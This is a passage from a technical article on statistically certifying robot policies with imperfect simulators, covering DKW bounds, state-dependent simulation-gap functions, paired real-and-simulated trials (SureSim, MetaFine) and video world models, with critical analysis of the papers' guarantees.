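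Vincent and colleagues leave the choice of α to the engineers and concede that it may be difficult. One obvious approach is to run the policy N times on hardware and compare the observed costs with the simulated distribution. By the DKW inequality, the error in the estimated gap can be as large as

√( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ),

which is 0.17 for 50 trials at δ = 0.05. Even if the 50 real trials matched the simulation perfectly, the engineers would have to allow for a gap of 0.17. Getting the error down to 0.05 takes 600 real trials, and 0.01 takes about 15,000.

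With fifty real trials, the engineers hardly need the simulator. If none of the trials fails, they can certify directly that the failure probability is at most 5.8%, while a bound based on an estimated α can't be below 17%.

The same is true for the rest of the cost distribution. Suppose the engineers know the simulated CDF exactly. At any cost, their cautious estimate of α is at least the simulated CDF minus the observed real CDF, plus the margin for N trials. Subtracting this estimate from the simulated CDF gives a lower bound no higher than the observed real CDF minus the margin. The engineers could get that lower bound from the real trials alone, so the simulated rollouts don't improve it.

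Estimating α can be worth the effort if the engineers reuse the estimate, for instance for the next ten versions of a controller. But α is specific to one policy, so reusing it assumes that the simulator's errors harm the new policy no more than the old one. δ doesn't include the chance that this assumption is wrong. The assumption is especially doubtful if an optimizer has since improved the policy in the same simulator.

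### Measuring errors in the robot's motion

Other researchers measure how well a model predicts the robot's movements. These measurements may carry over to a new policy better than a comparison of final costs. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames used them to derive the disturbances they added to their simulator. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) describes that work as treating the real world as deterministic and expressing the gap as a single number with a probabilistic guarantee.

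A limit on prediction error is useful for a new controller only if that controller keeps the robot in the kinds of states where the engineers measured the error. Even then, a limit that holds for 99% of time steps is exceeded, on average, once in every 100-step run. Random disturbances as large as the real error may also be much easier to handle than the error itself. If a worn wheel always pulls to the left, the error builds up over the run, whereas random pushes to the left and right largely cancel.

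Sangeerth and colleagues let the gap vary with the robot's state and the control input. Their method compares a simple mathematical model with a detailed random simulator:

1. Choose a grid of states that covers the whole state space, and a finite list of inputs.
2. For each state and input, run the simulator for one time step many times, and compare the average next state with the model's prediction.
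3. Fit a function of state and input that is at least as large as every observed difference, with a margin for the error in the averages.
4. Add a second margin for states between the grid points.
5. Design a controller that meets the specification for every error within this function.

The third step assumes a known upper bound on the variance of the next state. The fourth assumes that a small change in the current state causes at most a proportionately small change in the next state, which hard contacts can violate.

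They tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. A controller that used an earlier, deterministic version of the gap hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting state. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. In a second test, the average path of a simulated pendulum stayed inside its safe range.

For the TurtleBot, the paper claims a guarantee of 95.95%, but the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and input at a time. The controller needs the gap function to hold for all states and inputs at once, which requires a correction for multiple comparisons. The stated grid would also require more than two trillion simulated steps, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 8.7 hours of data collection. The guarantee also covers only the average trajectory, which could pass safely between two obstacles while individual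 runs hit them. The 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence. Applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to them gives 95% confidence that the controller fails in at most 0.3% of runs from the starting state tested.

That certificate still applies to Gazebo, not to the real robot. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work.

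### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require a value for α. Engineers test the policy on n cases both on the robot and in the simulator, matching the object, its position and the lighting as closely as they can. They also simulate many more cases from the same population. The estimate of the policy's average real score is

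average simulated score over all cases + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

Suppose the real robot succeeds in 42 of 60 cases, the simulator succeeds in 48 of the same 60, and the success rate over all the simulated cases is 82%. The simulator overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points on the 60 shared cases, so the estimate for the real robot is 72%. This estimate equals the true value on average over repeated experiments, however inaccurate the simulator is.

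Accuracy affects how much the estimate varies. With plenty of simulated cases, its variance is about

variance of (real score − simulated score) / n,

compared with the variance of the real scores divided by n if the engineers use hardware alone. The simulator therefore helps only if it predicts the outcome of individual cases. Imagine a robot that fails in 20% of cases and two simulators that also fail in 20%. Both have a simulator gap of zero for failures. If the first simulator fails in exactly the same cases as the robot, every difference is zero. If the second fails in unrelated cases, the differences have a variance of 0.32, twice the 0.16 of the real scores, and the engineers would do better without it. When real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation has to exceed 0.5 for the simulator to help.

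In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combined this estimate with the betting bounds of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to get confidence intervals that are valid for a finite number of trials. They tested the method, called SureSim, on a Franka robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph.

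The experiments used two policies. The first was a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It had learned from 200 demonstrations to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and the experiments tested how well it handled other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, further trained on seven objects. Each run earned a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

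Matching a real run with a simulated one is difficult because a small shift in the object's position can change the outcome. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for both runs. They also simulated 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one and averaged the scores. In each experiment they drew 60 pairs at random from the available data, computed a 90% interval, and repeated this 100 times:

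| Policy and starting positions | Extra simulated cases | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The last column shows how many fewer real trials SureSim needed than a betting interval built from real trials alone to reach the same average width. For the diffusion policy, the average width fell from 0.187 to 0.160. If width depended only on the variances, the savings in the first two rows would be 48% and 35%, so the finite-sample guarantee removes a good part of the savings. In the first row, each real score was the average of five runs, one from each starting position, so 60 pairs required 300 runs on the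 robot.

Badithela and colleagues reused simulated cases to reach 50,000, but SureSim's intervals stopped shrinking within the first 5,000 because by then the 60 differences were the only important source of error.

They also tried an older way of combining the two kinds of data, control variates with Chebyshev's inequality, which estimates a variance from the pairs and then treats the estimate as exact. In some tests where they knew the true average, its intervals were narrower than SureSim's, but its coverage fell below the stated confidence level as they added simulated cases. SureSim's coverage stayed above that level.

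SureSim assumes that the paired and extra cases come from the same population, which its hardware experiments don't fully satisfy. The extra cases used 3D models from a public library, because nobody has thousands of real objects with matching models. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired cases and 0.772 on the extra ones, so the formula lowers the real average of 0.825 by nearly 0.05. This correction is proper if the library represents the objects the robot will meet, but if the 120 real objects represent them instead, it is a bias that the interval doesn't account for.

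### A nearly flawless policy

With the three easier starting positions, π0 had an average real score of 0.983, and the simulator did not help. Safety certification is similar, because the policy rarely fails and the simulator would have to predict exactly when it does.

Unless the engineers assume something about the simulator, no valid fixed rule can use simulations to certify a lower failure probability than n successful real trials would allow on their own. Even if every simulated trial also succeeds, the robot might have a fault that the simulator never reproduces, such as a loose connector, and only the real trials can reveal it. Certifying a failure probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence therefore takes 299 successful trials on the real robot, however many simulations accompany them.

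An assumption about the simulator can reduce that number, but the certificate then depends on the assumption being true. Paired trials are more useful for estimating the average performance of a policy that fails fairly often.

### The 2026 hybrid protocol for manipulation

In MetaFine, a framework for testing precise manipulation tasks, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scan a real scene with a mobile phone, reconstruct it in the simulator, and use paired trials to correct the simulated success rate. Their paper is also called *Beyond Binary Success* but is unrelated to the one that introduced N-SCORE.

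They tested π0 and its successor π0.5 on a grasping task, with three sets of 20 paired trials for each policy:

| | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates from 20 real trials | 55% to 75% | 55% to 65% |
| Standard deviation across the three sets | 11.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Standard deviation after correction | 2.6 points | 2.9 points |

π0.5 succeeded in 55% of one set of hardware trials. The corrected estimate was 66%, close to the 65% measured in a larger set of hardware trials.

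Judging by the counts behind these figures, much of the improvement seems to be luck. The robot and the simulator disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs for π0.5 and in 15 for π0. By the variance formula, corrected estimates from 20 pairs should have standard deviations of about 12 and 11 points, no better than using the real trials alone. Even with the best possible weight on the simulated scores, the standard deviation would be just under 10 points for both policies. Three sets per policy are too few to show that the protocol reliably does better than that.

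### Video and world models as simulators

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each action. A policy that acts on images can run inside such a model, responding to each generated image until the task ends. Badithela and colleagues note that engineers can set up a new scene from text or an image, which is much quicker than building one in a physics simulator. But the models sometimes generate impossible events and still do not reproduce real dynamics reliably.

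The bounds also apply to rollouts generated as video. However, generated video doesn't include contact forces or object positions, so someone has to judge from the images whether the task succeeded. The simulator gap therefore includes errors in judging the video as well as errors in generating it.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behavior, uses the term *outcome preservation* for the property that a generated run succeeds exactly when the real one would have. It describes two systems that rely on people to judge the results. In VeoEval, policies run inside Google's Veo video model under normal, unfamiliar and deliberately difficult conditions, and a person scores each run. For GigaWorld-1, people rate long generated runs on a four-level scale that combines task success with the realism of the video. A second model then learns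 to imitate their ratings, so it can score far more runs than people could watch.

A person who watches only the generated video can't tell whether the real robot would have dropped the cup, so checking this takes paired trials. The real failure probability is at most the generated one plus the probability that the real robot fails and the paired generated run counts as a success. If 50 pairs include no such case, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on that second probability is 5.8%. The engineers can use this limit as α if they set aside a share of δ for it.

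Most of the evidence for simulators of either kind concerns averages and rankings. Badithela and colleagues cite a growing number of studies, including work on video models, in which simulated results correlate well with real ones across policies or conditions. Such correlations help decide which policy to test next, but they don't support a bound on failure probability. For example, a video model in which every policy failed half as often as in reality would rank all policies correctly, but a policy that fails in 10% of real runs would appear to fail in 5%. Badithela and colleagues leave measuring the case-by-case agreement between video models and real trials to future work.
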